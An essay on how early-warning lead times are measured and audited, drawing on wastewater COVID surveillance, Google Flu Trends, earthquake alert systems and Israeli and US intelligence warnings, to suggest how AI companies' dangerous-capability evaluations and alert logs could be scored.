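Much of the disagreement came from how researchers measured the head start. Bibby and colleagues pointed out that many studies back-dated their results to the day someone collected the sample. Sewage can take up to 35 hours to reach a treatment plant, workers often collect it over 24 hours, and the laboratory then has to process it. Some laboratories also wait to fill a batch of samples. A standard system can produce a result one to three days after the virus leaves the body, but it can easily take longer.

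Bibby and colleagues estimated the plausible lead by combining the fastest and slowest likely times for each step. They assumed that people could get a clinical test as soon as they had symptoms. In the table, day 0 is the day symptoms begin.

| Step | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Virus appears in stool | Day −2 | Day 3 |
| Time from stool to sewage result | 1 day | 3 days |
| Sewage result available | Day −1 | Day 6 |
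| Clinical test result available | Day 0 | Day 3 |

Sewage results could arrive anywhere from four days before clinical results (day −1 against day 3) to six days after them (day 6 against day 0). So where clinical testing is quick, sewage may give no early warning. This range assumes that sewage tests make no errors. Sewage testing does better where clinical tests are scarce or slow, or where many infected people never have symptoms and so never seek a test.

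A study of sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, shows how much the measured lead can depend on the choice of dates. In the team's early version, posted in spring 2020, sludge led test data by seven days and hospital admissions by three. The version by Peccia, Zulli, Brackney and colleagues that *Nature Biotechnology* published that September separated the day a clinic took a patient's sample from the day officials reported the result. Sludge led the first date by 0–2 days, the second by 6–8 days, and hospital admissions by 1–4 days. Johns Hopkins' review of the paper, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, attributes the 6–8 day lead to delays in reporting the tests.

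Most of the week's head start came from slow paperwork at the clinics. Publicity for the paper still used the larger number, with Medical Xpress (2020) quoting Peccia as saying "we're five to seven days ahead". That would be a fair description if officials had received the sludge results on the day of collection. If the results took one to three days, as Bibby and colleagues estimate for a standard system, the lead over reported tests would shrink from 6–8 days to 3–7. With the same delay, the sludge results would have arrived anywhere from three days before to two days after news of hospital admissions, assuming officials learned of admissions the same day.

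D'Aoust, Graber and colleagues (2021) found in *Catching a resurgence* that coronavirus RNA in Ottawa's sewage surged 48 hours before reported cases rose. They took samples every two days, so the lead was only one sampling interval. After collection, each sample could wait up to eight hours and then needed 12 to 17 hours of mixing before the later laboratory steps. If the 48 hours run from the end of collection, the waiting and mixing took up to about half of the lead.

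Even with honest dates there would be no single lead time, as Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Making Waves*, argue. All three worked for a company that tests wastewater, so they had little commercial reason to play down its head start. They distinguish three uses:

- **Finding the first infections in a place.** The lead is the time between finding the virus in sewage and finding a case in some other way. It may be one to six days if nobody is looking for cases, but almost nothing if everyone in a building takes a test every day.
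- **Following the trend in a city.** Researchers shift the curve of reported cases back day by day until it best matches the sewage curve, and call that shift the lead. Published values were mostly two to eight days. But several shifts often fit almost equally well, and in one Wisconsin study the best one varied from zero to six days between treatment plants.
- **Spotting a sudden burst of infections, such as after a holiday.** The lead would be the time until another system noticed the burst. Researchers had barely tested this use, partly because holidays also distort the case counts that they would check it against.

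Olesen and colleagues suspect that, for following trends, sewage data is more useful as an independent check on clinical data than as a source of a few days' warning. AI evaluations may be useful in a similar way, because a test that gives no earlier warning than other evidence can still help a company decide whether to believe that evidence.

The dispute produced no common standard. *Lead time of early warning by wastewater surveillance for COVID-19* (Kumar, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that reports from around the world were not comparable. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* (2026) still cites leads of about 1 to 28 days.

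Some projects did leave a record that others can check. For *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids*, researchers sampled eight treatment plants in northern California every day and posted the results on a website within 24 hours, so anyone can see when the information became available. Norway's health institute published weekly reports on its clinical data while it ran a sewage pilot, so *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* could compare what each source had shown at the time. In two successive weeks of autumn 2022, the official report described infections as flat or slightly falling while the sewage showed a slight rise. A new wave followed, so the sewage had given a real early warning. But the sewage readings fluctuated from week to week, and at the time nobody could tell whether a given rise was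 real or noise.

### Google Flu Trends and the danger of fitting the past

A warning system can also look good in a reconstruction because its designers built it from the same events. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with several years of CDC data on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 terms that together fitted best. The CDC's figures took one to two weeks to appear, whereas Google's took about a day. The model had an average correlation of 0.90 with the data used to build it, and 0.97 with data from the 2007–08 season, which the engineers had held back.

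In spring 2009 a new flu strain spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends underestimated it. Google revised the model, which then overestimated flu. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice the share of flu-related visits that the CDC recorded. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

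Among 50 million search terms, many will match past flu seasons by chance or because they also peak in winter. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand. A model built from such terms may partly detect winter rather than flu, so it could fail when flu arrives in spring. The season held back for testing didn't reveal this weakness because it was another ordinary winter.

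Lazer and colleagues also compared Flu Trends with the CDC's own figures from three weeks earlier. The old figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels, so although Flu Trends was faster than the CDC, a health official would have done better to assume that little had changed in three weeks. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, so the search data did contain some useful information.

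AI developers run a similar risk when they tune a test on models whose abilities they already know. If they choose the questions and the alert threshold so that the alarm would have gone off before last year's model became dangerous, that is no evidence that it will work next year. Holding back one model from the same family may not help much, for the same reason that one more ordinary winter did not help Google. A developer needs to fix the test and its threshold, then judge it only on models that come afterwards.

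### Reconstructing an AI warning

At an AI company, test logs, committee minutes and the date of an internal alert can establish when lead time began.

An auditor must date any rival source of warning in the same way. Suppose a company saves a model on 1 March, its safety committee learns on 1 April that the model has passed an alert threshold, and an outside laboratory publishes the same finding on 10 April. Counting from the day the model was saved, the company's test has a 40-day lead over the laboratory. The lead shrinks to nine days when counted from the day the committee learned the result. If the laboratory had emailed its finding to the company on 25 March, the company's test would be a week behind.

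An evaluation's head start should be measured against the best alternative source of warning. For AI, this might be a public benchmark, an outside tester, users who discover the ability by chance, or a trend line through the scores of earlier models. If extending that line would have predicted the same month for crossing the danger threshold, the evaluation added little warning, however early it came. An average head start can also hide large differences between cases. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 outbreak reports on ProMED with WHO's reports of the same outbreaks. ProMED was about four days faster on average, but individual reports ranged from 54 days earlier than WHO's to 37 days later.

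Finally, someone has to count the dangers that the tests missed. Auditors should start from every model known to have the dangerous ability, whoever discovered it, and then look for an earlier alert. If they start from a company's list of alerts, every event they examine will have an alert, and they won't find the misses.

Some dangers will be missing even from that list. Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent sources, a method called capture–recapture. Suppose two teams test the same models for threshold crossings. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's crossings. If it also found two thirds of all crossings, there were 15 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so they both missed about one. Like the detection formula of Bova and colleagues, this method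 assumes that the teams' misses are independent. If both teams use the same weak elicitation, they will have missed more crossings than the method estimates. The estimate would also be very rough because AI has had so few crossings.

Recent records are the least reliable, because the dangers that take longest to find haven't been found yet. A review at the end of 2026 can include a danger in a 2026 model only if someone found it that year. If someone finds another in 2029, the average detection lag for 2026 models will increase. So a company's latest figures will tend to look better than its older ones even if its testing hasn't improved.

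Another weakness is that researchers usually have to estimate when an outbreak began. AI companies have an advantage here because they can store old models and test them again. If a better method shows that a model from January already had an ability that testers first noticed in June, the detection lag was at least five months. The new method may still miss the ability in an even older model, so retesting can only lengthen the known lag. Public health agencies can't store outbreaks and retest them, but they can add synthetic outbreaks with known start dates to their data.

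## Alert records: how earthquake warnings are scored

Seismic instruments record to a fraction of a second when strong shaking reaches each place, whereas epidemiologists usually have to estimate when an outbreak began. Seismologists can compare the shaking times with the alert times to check whether a warning came soon enough in each place.

Earthquake early warning is not earthquake prediction. A warning system detects an earthquake that has already begun and sends an alert to places that the strong shaking hasn't reached yet. (Predictions of future earthquakes need a different test, in which someone seals the forecast in advance and scores it later.)

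Early warning works because an earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage. S-waves follow at about 3.5 kilometres a second and carry most of the strong shaking. Sensors near where the earthquake starts pick up the P-waves and send the data to a processing centre. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and uses these to estimate how hard the ground will shake in each area. The alert then travels by phone, internet or broadcast, far faster than any seismic wave.

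The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs such a system, ShakeAlert, for California, Oregon and Washington. Where sensors are dense, it typically publishes its first alert 4 to 6 seconds after an earthquake starts (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*). S-waves take 29 seconds to travel 100 kilometres, so if the alert goes out after 5 seconds and takes another 5 to reach people's phones, people at that distance have a lead time of 19 seconds. McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, which leaves 4 to 14 seconds of usable warning. Within 35 kilometres, where the shaking is often worst, the S-waves arrive before the alert.

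### Why a long warning has to rest on weak evidence

Faster computers and phones would shrink that zone, but warning times would still be limited because large and small earthquakes begin in the same way, so a system can't predict at the start how large an earthquake will become. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning a system could give under this limit if it had no delays and always measured the earthquake's location and current size exactly.

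Only a large earthquake can shake the ground strongly at a distance, so even a perfect system has to wait until the earthquake is large. Minson and colleagues generously assume that the system can recognise a given magnitude in half the time the earthquake takes to reach it. They base this on the tendency of earthquakes to build up and die down symmetrically, which means that one still gaining strength after 3 seconds will probably last at least 6. The system still needs about 18 seconds to tell a user 65 kilometres away to expect shaking above 10%g (a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity). S-waves cover that distance in just under 19 seconds, so the user has almost no time left.

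In a more favourable example, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south along the San Andreas Fault towards San Francisco. The table shows when the perfect system could alert the city, depending on the level of predicted shaking that triggers an alert. Shaking of 2%g is light and 20%g is very strong.

| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Time since the earthquake began | Magnitude so far | Warning before shaking of that strength |
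|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g | about 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | about 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | about 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20%g | about 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

To get the longest warning, people in San Francisco have to accept alerts while an earthquake is still far away and expected to affect the city only slightly. Most earthquakes that reach this stage will stop growing, and the city will hardly feel them. A train operator might accept many such false alarms, since the trains only have to slow down briefly. Someone whose response is expensive would probably set a higher threshold for alerts and get a shorter warning or none.

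Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that shaking varies so much from place to place that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome, even if the system had the right magnitude and location. Misses would be more common than false alarms. A low alert threshold would produce many false alarms, but also the fewest misses and the best results overall.

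AI developers face the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay, so a developer that promises both long warnings and very few false alarms should have to explain how its tests avoid that tradeoff.

### One earthquake, many scores

To score an alert, seismologists first choose how much shaking counts as dangerous. ShakeAlert uses level 6 on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale (MMI), which describes the effects of shaking at a particular place. Magnitude, by contrast, describes the size of the whole earthquake. Each place then gets one of four results:

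- **Timely:** the alert arrives before the dangerous shaking, with enough time to act.
- **Late:** the alert arrives too close to the shaking, or after it.
- **Missed:** dangerous shaking occurs without an alert.
- **False:** an alert arrives, but the shaking stays below the dangerous level.

One earthquake can produce a timely alert in one place and a missed alert in another. In March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Tohoku region of north-eastern Japan. *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Hoshiba, Iwakiri and colleagues, 2011) reports that the national warning system first estimated a magnitude of 4.3, 5.4 seconds after a sensor picked up the earthquake. At 8.6 seconds the estimate rose to 7.2, and the Japan Meteorological Agency warned the public in Tohoku at least 15 seconds before strong shaking began there. The agency never extended the warning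 to Tokyo, where the system predicted intensity 4 on Japan's scale but the shaking reached 5-upper, above the level that calls for a warning.

The lead time also depends on which point in the shaking it is measured to. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, ran recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023 through EPIC, the fastest of ShakeAlert's detection programs. At one station in the city of Antakya, the simulated alert came 25 seconds before the S-waves and 64 seconds before the strongest shaking. Someone who couldn't move safely once the S-waves arrived would have had only the 25 seconds.

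Like an average detection lag, an average lead time can mislead if it leaves out the misses. Suppose an earthquake strongly shakes ten towns. One system warns all ten, with an average lead time of 12 seconds. Another warns only the three most distant towns, with an average of 30 seconds. The second system has a much higher average, although it gives seven towns no warning.

The replay of the Turkish earthquake shows the same problem with realistic data. Marcou and colleagues tried several alert thresholds and allowed for delays in reaching phones. In Gaziantep, near the start of the earthquake, people got about 5 seconds of warning at every threshold they tried. With the threshold at an expected MMI of 5, 52% of people who experienced MMI 7 got no alert, and no one in Antakya got one, though the shaking there reached MMI 9. With the threshold at 3 or 4, nearly everyone who experienced MMI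 7 or more got an alert, and people in Antakya had about 35 seconds of warning. A summary covering only people who received an alert would leave out most of this difference.

ShakeAlert's testers use two measures together. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that get at least 10 seconds' warning in simulations, so every miss lowers it. The second is the share of alerted places where at least moderate shaking follows the alert. Alerting everyone to everything would raise the first measure but lower the second. A new version of the software should improve the first measure in some important category without making the second much worse.

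### ShakeAlert's record

ShakeAlert's testers added these measures after the system's disappointing performance in July 2019, when earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, California. Before 2019, their tests mostly rewarded the system for matching the official record of small and moderate earthquakes. This made false alarms very rare, but nobody had discovered that the software had trouble following a large earthquake as it grew. McGuire and colleagues report that the system gave no significant warning of strong shaking in the first Ridgecrest earthquake. In the second, 25–30% of places with MMI 6 could have had roughly 5 to 10 seconds of warning. No place with recorded shaking of MMI 7 or more could have had a usable warning, even with instant delivery.

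Late sensor data caused only part of the problem. The software also relied so heavily on the first few seconds of P-waves that its estimate could never have reached magnitude 7.1. USGS and its partners then spent years revising the software. When a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ferndale, California, in 2022, the system gave 0 to 12 seconds' warning at places with MMI 8 shaking and 0 to 23 seconds at places with MMI 6.

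Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, reviewed every event that ShakeAlert rated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023. Of the 95 events, 94 were real earthquakes. They classed seven events as false because no catalogued earthquake matched the system's time and location, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. They classed three more as missed because the system's location was more than 100 kilometres out. The system also produced no result for four earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more.

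Another summary of the same period has quite different totals. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes, seven with the wrong location and five with too low a magnitude. An earlier report for the same service, *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Rowan, 2022), counts 51 public alerts by the end of 2021, more than the later report counts for a period 20 months longer. The two reports must define an alert differently. A badly located earthquake is especially hard to classify, because it can cause a false alarm in one place and a miss in another. Comparing such totals requires the list of events behind them.

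Alerts can also be delayed on the way to the public, so ShakeAlert could detect an earthquake early enough and still warn people too late. Warnings sent through the federal government's Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started, whereas phone apps generally delivered theirs within five seconds.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert made the opposite kind of error, sending phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS said this was probably the first time it had issued a completely false earthquake report, according to Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025). The list that Lux and colleagues reviewed includes one earlier event with no real earthquake, though it may never have reached the public.

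Less than six weeks later, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirmed the error and gave a preliminary explanation. The software had misread data from five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one was broken, and one had picked up local noise. EPIC normally needs at least four stations to detect an earthquake. This protects against separate faults, but much less against one that affects several stations at once.

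### Japan's record before and after 2011

Kikuta, Hirano and colleagues, in *Earthquake Early Warning of JMA*, count 17 public warnings from Japan's system in the 41 months between its start and the Tohoku earthquake, and 45 in the 19 days from the main earthquake. Power cuts and broken connections disrupted the system at first, and for several days it confused simultaneous aftershocks in different places.

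Hoshiba and colleagues report that the agency issued appropriate warnings for 15 of the 22 earthquakes that reached 5-lower, the level that calls for a public warning, and failed on the other seven, about a third. In 11 of the 45 cases with a warning, nobody recorded shaking above intensity 2, which is very weak. The false-alarm share is 24% if only those 11 count as false alarms, and 67% if every warning except the 15 appropriate ones counts. Kikuta and colleagues use a definition between these two, with intensity 3 as the limit. They count 27 false alarms among the 96 warnings issued between the main earthquake and the end of 2011, or 28%.

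The Japan Meteorological Agency publishes its errors alongside its successes. Its monthly report on warnings, *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2025), lists two warnings for July 2025, with the predicted and observed intensity and the number of seconds each warning took. A second table lists earthquakes that were strong enough for a warning but didn't get one. On 3 July, for example, the system predicted intensity 4 for an earthquake that reached 6-lower.

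The previous month was worse. The Japan Meteorological Agency lists two warnings for June, both for earthquakes that fell short of the warning level, and one earthquake that reached that level without a warning. In August it issued no warnings but still published a report. Because the agency also reports on months without warnings, readers can distinguish them from months with missing records.

### How the BBC checked Google's alerts in Turkey

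Google runs an earthquake warning system that uses the accelerometers, or motion detectors, in Android phones. When many phones in an area shake at once, Google's software estimates the earthquake's location and size. Google then sends a silent "Be Aware" notification where it expects light shaking and a "Take Action" alert where it expects stronger shaking. The "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb.

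The magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 6 February 2023 struck southern Turkey at 4:17 in the morning, when only the loud alert would have woken people. It and a second large earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. Google told the BBC that its alert had gone to millions of people before the first earthquake. "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts," its product lead said, as IntelliNews reported. BBC journalists visited three cities and asked hundreds of people, but found nobody who had received a warning of the first earthquake and only a few who had received one before the second.

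In July 2025 Google's engineers published an account of the system in the journal *Science*, including what had gone wrong. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, Google sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake. About ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds' warning. Half a million people got the weaker notification. Google's count reaches "millions" only with the second earthquake, for which it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million weaker ones.

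The BBC's simple method gave good reason to doubt that a loud alert had reached millions of people. If 1% of people in those cities had received one, a random sample of 300 would have had only a 5% chance of including none of them. The journalists didn't choose people at random, and some may have forgotten an alert or slept through a silent one, so the search couldn't give a precise figure. Only Google's records could show how many alerts it had sent and why there were so few.

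The cause was that Google's software underestimated the magnitude, putting it at 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of that size shakes strongly only near its epicentre, so hardly any phones were inside the area for loud alerts. The physical limit can't fully explain so large an error. In the replay by Marcou and colleagues, EPIC estimated magnitude 5.6 after 4.6 seconds and 6.7 after 12.6 seconds. The later estimate was still more than one unit too low, but it was high enough to warn most people in danger when the alert threshold was low. However, EPIC had data from a dense network of seismometers, which are less noisy than phones.

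Google blamed limitations in its detection algorithms. After revising them, its researchers simulated the first earthquake again, and in the simulation the new version sent 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware notifications. This suggests that the phones had collected enough data but the old software had analyzed it incorrectly. The simulation is weaker evidence of how the system will perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers revised the software after studying this one, much as Google had fitted Flu Trends to past winters. A replay provides stronger evidence when it is a routine test on events that the engineers haven't used for tuning.

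Google's system alerted over 16 million people when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Turkey in April 2025, and Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, report 90% true positives and 99% precision (the share of alerts that were correct). But a magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 250 times as much energy as a magnitude 6.2 one, so these results don't show that Google has fixed the problem with very large earthquakes. The March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar was much closer in size to the magnitude 7.8 one. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there but had not received an answer by the time it published.

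Google's publicity also shows how easily misses can drop out of a record. The blog post *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, July 2025) describes in detail three earthquakes for which the alerts succeeded, and doesn't discuss the failure of February 2023. It also reports that 85% of the more than 1.5 million people who answered a survey found the alerts very helpful. Google had put the survey inside the alerts, so people who never got an alert couldn't answer it.

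### An alert log for AI

An AI company could publish a log like Japan's monthly reports. Each test of each model would have its own row, with the dates when the company built the model, ran the test and read the result. The row would also give the score, the alert threshold that day, and the date when any alert reached the person responsible for acting on it. Tests that raised no alert need rows too. If someone later finds that a model had the dangerous ability, readers can then check whether the company had tested the model and what it concluded.

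If a company worries that such a log would reveal secrets or help attackers, it could reasonably leave out the questions and the model's answers, and perhaps publish some rows after a delay. But the log should still list every test, because outsiders couldn't otherwise tell how many were missing.

The people who were supposed to receive the alerts should be able to confirm the log. They might include the AI company's security staff and safety committee members, and a government agency outside the company. If the log shows that the testing team sent an alert on 3 March but the head of security first read it on 20 March, the lead time starts on 20 March. The testing team could still honestly report that it sent the alert on time, just as Google's product lead was confident that the company's system had sent alerts.

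Missed warnings would be much harder to record for AI than for earthquakes. Japan measures shaking at more than 4,000 places whether or not there has been a warning, so a strong earthquake that came without a warning is identified within minutes. No comparable instrument detects when an AI model becomes able to help with a biological weapon. If a company's own test misses the ability, the log will show an ordinary result and no alert until an outside tester, a user or a later, better test reveals the error.

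A complete and accurate log is little help in judging how a warning system performs in severe events if it contains hardly any. The Congressional Research Service counted 41 public ShakeAlert alerts, all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. Marcou and colleagues point out that no traditional warning network has yet been tested by an earthquake above magnitude 7.5 directly beneath a large population on land, so performance in such an earthquake remains uncertain. Japan's 17 warnings before March 2011 also gave little idea of how its system would perform during hundreds of aftershocks. ShakeAlert's testers try to fill the gap by running recordings of large Japanese earthquakes, and some synthetic ones, through their software.

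AI companies would have even fewer events to score. If a company logged five threshold crossings, each with a timely alert, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence, assuming the crossings are independent and equally likely to be missed). The company would need 29 timely alerts in a row to show, with the same confidence, that its alerts come in time for at least nine in ten crossings.

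## Inquiries and audits: how intelligence warning claims were checked

Surprise attacks are too rare for anyone to score warnings of them monthly, as Japan does for earthquakes. Outsiders have instead checked intelligence agencies' warning claims through inquiries and audits. After a missed attack, an inquiry can reconstruct what the agency knew and when it told anyone. Israel's failure in 1973 led to such an inquiry. An audit can test a prediction before its deadline by examining whether the evidence supports it. A US missile forecast of 1995 went through three audits in under three years.

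### Israel's promise of 48 hours

In 1973 Israel's army depended on reservists, and an orderly call-up took about 48 hours. Israel's leaders expected at least that much notice of an attack, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had assured the army that he could give warning in time for a call-up.

At about 04:30 on 6 October, the fast of Yom Kippur, Zeira told the army that Egypt and Syria would attack at 18:00. They attacked at about 14:00. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, called this warning "totally insufficient". It came 9.5 hours before the attack, but the response needed 48 hours, so it was 38.5 hours too late. If Zeira had been right about 18:00, it would still have been 34.5 hours too late.

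The Agranat Commission found that military intelligence had received numerous warning reports in the days before the attack, and that the enemy forces facing Israel were larger than ever. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October and again on the night before the attack. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Israel's political and military leaders didn't know this, because military intelligence gave them a single assessment that the probability of war was still "low".

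Zeira and his research staff had explained the signs away with a theory known as "the conception". They believed Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt didn't yet have that air power, so they thought its massed troops were on exercise and Syria's were defensive. They could fit any new report of troop movements into the same explanation.

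Zeira also told the commission that Egypt had massed its troops in the same way in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, each time for a drill. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Zeira said an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it as evidence of a drill.

### The listening devices

Israel also had secret taps on Egyptian communications, known as the "special means", which its leaders counted on to reveal preparations for war. From June 1973 Israel used them only intermittently because it feared Egypt would find them, and only Zeira could order them turned on, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Colonel Menachem Digli testified that in the week before the war he asked Zeira two or three times a day to turn them on. Zeira refused until midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack.

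The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked Zeira whether the devices were on. He told them they were, according to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whose account appears in The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment*. If that is right, the two men, already uneasy about the build-up, were reassured by the lack of a warning from devices that were switched off. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz examines whether Zeira misled them deliberately and how likely the devices were to have given a warning at all.

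The public could learn little of this from the inquiry at the time. In the English extracts of its interim report, the Agranat Commission says only that Zeira failed to take "additional measures that were at his disposal". Israel released Digli's testimony 40 years after the war. A published inquiry can therefore be accurate and still leave out information outsiders need to judge the warning system. The episode also suggests asking an AI company that reports no alerts whether it ran its best tests during that period.

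### The same errors in 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military's summaries of its own inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a similar failure. Intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale attack more than a year before 7 October, but had judged it unrealistic. They believed Hamas wanted to avoid a major war and could at most carry out a much smaller raid.

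On the night before Hamas's attack, Israeli officers noticed several unusual signs, including that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Hamas had done this before without attacking, and the officers again found an innocent explanation. Senior commanders discussed the signs during the night but had not put the forces around Gaza on full alert when the assault began at 6:29 a.m.

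In 1973 the alert came too late, and in 2023 the troops who needed one never got it, which makes the second case a complete miss. Israel was equally unprepared for a surprise attack both times because it was confident that it would be warned. The Agranat Commission found that the army of 1973 had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with its regular forces alone, because it relied totally on the promised warning. The inquiries of 2025 found that the military had not prepared for a surprise attack on the scale of 7 October and had assumed that intelligence would warn of one.

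### The problem of hindsight

An inquiry into a surprise attack works backwards from the event, so it easily finds the reports that pointed to the attack. Before the attack, analysts had to pick out those reports from many others that pointed elsewhere. Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, calling the useful reports "signals" and the rest "noise".

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked them to estimate the likelihood of each possible outcome as if they didn't know. They still rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did. Members of an inquiry can hardly avoid the same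 bias, since they already know what happened.

An officer who raised the alarm at each of Zeira's four build-ups would have given three false alarms and one correct warning, and each alarm would have meant calling civilians away from their jobs. If we looked only at October 1973, when war followed, massed troops would seem a perfect warning sign. The army had raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 against Zeira's advice, and when no attack came, he seemed to have been right.

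This defence of Zeira has limits. The October deployment was larger than the earlier ones and more clearly directed at the fronts, so he had reason to treat it differently. The Agranat Commission also held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up about a week before the war, even without knowing what the enemy intended. It might have been reasonable to accept three unnecessary call-ups in order to be ready on the fourth occasion.

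To find out whether analysts could have told the difference in advance, an inquiry would also need the reports from the quiet periods. It could remove the dates and outcomes, give all four sets to experienced analysts who don't know the history, and ask them which one came before a war. This is hardly possible for Yom Kippur, because any suitable analyst would recognise the events. It would be easier for AI, where a company could give outside experts the test results for ten old models, with the names removed, and ask which ones should have triggered an alert. The company would need to have kept the results for the harmless models too.

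The commission found "no grounds" for Zeira's absolute promise of timely warning, a conclusion that did not require hindsight. An auditor could have reached it in September 1973 by asking which sources the promise depended on, how often they were switched on, and what the army would do if they failed.

### The missile forecast of 1995

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies judged that in the next 15 years no country beyond the five declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Their estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), better known as NIE 95-19, also includes their judgement that they would probably detect any country's home-grown long-range missile programme "many years before deployment". The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence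 Community's Report on the Missile Threat* quotes a more exact version from the same estimate, that flight tests would normally give "a minimum of five years warning".

Some officials in the Clinton administration used the forecast to justify putting off a national missile defence, as the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee observed at a hearing in 1996. The administration planned to develop the technology but stay three years away from deployment until a threat justified going further. With five years' warning and a three-year response, the United States would have two years to spare. As in Israel, the plan was safe only if the warning came when the agencies said it would.

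Republicans in Congress who wanted a missile defence sooner attacked the estimate, some accused its analysts of bending to political pressure, and three reviews followed.

### What the auditors could tell from the text

The first came from Congress's own auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, asked them to examine the estimate and compare it with two from 1993. For GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), the auditors drew up five standards from the published views of senior intelligence officials, three commissions and a CIA manual:

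- Put the certainty of key judgements in numbers where feasible, and don't overstate it.
- State the assumptions.
- Explore unlikely events that would dramatically change the conclusion.
- Include dissenting views.
- Say what the agencies don't know, if it could matter.

NIE 95-19 met only the last two, by recording 12 dissents and including a section on gaps in the intelligence. But the analysts worded the main judgement as if it were 100% certain, although they acknowledged "substantial uncertainties" elsewhere. For most other judgements they used words such as "likely" and "probably", which different readers understand differently. GAO cites a former official's example of a "small but significant" chance, which one reader might take to mean 1% and another 20%.

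The auditors also found that the analysts had presented some assumptions as conclusions. One was that no country with intercontinental missiles would sell them. The analysts supported this with only one paragraph, which cited an international agreement to limit missile exports and the seller's presumed fear that a buyer might use the missiles against it. They gave no evidence about whether members of the agreement had sold missiles or missile technology before.

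GAO had to leave its detailed examples out of the public report because they were secret. The CIA released the estimate in 2024 with parts blacked out, so anyone can compare the opening with the later pages. The National Intelligence Council states at the start that no new country will have such a missile, but near the end it calls the likelihood of a developing country building one by 2010 "low". It also says North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres "as early as 2010" if its programme were more aggressive and faster than the analysts expected. A 10,000-kilometre missile could reach much of the western United States. GAO was therefore right that the estimate's main conclusion was more certain than the analysis behind it.

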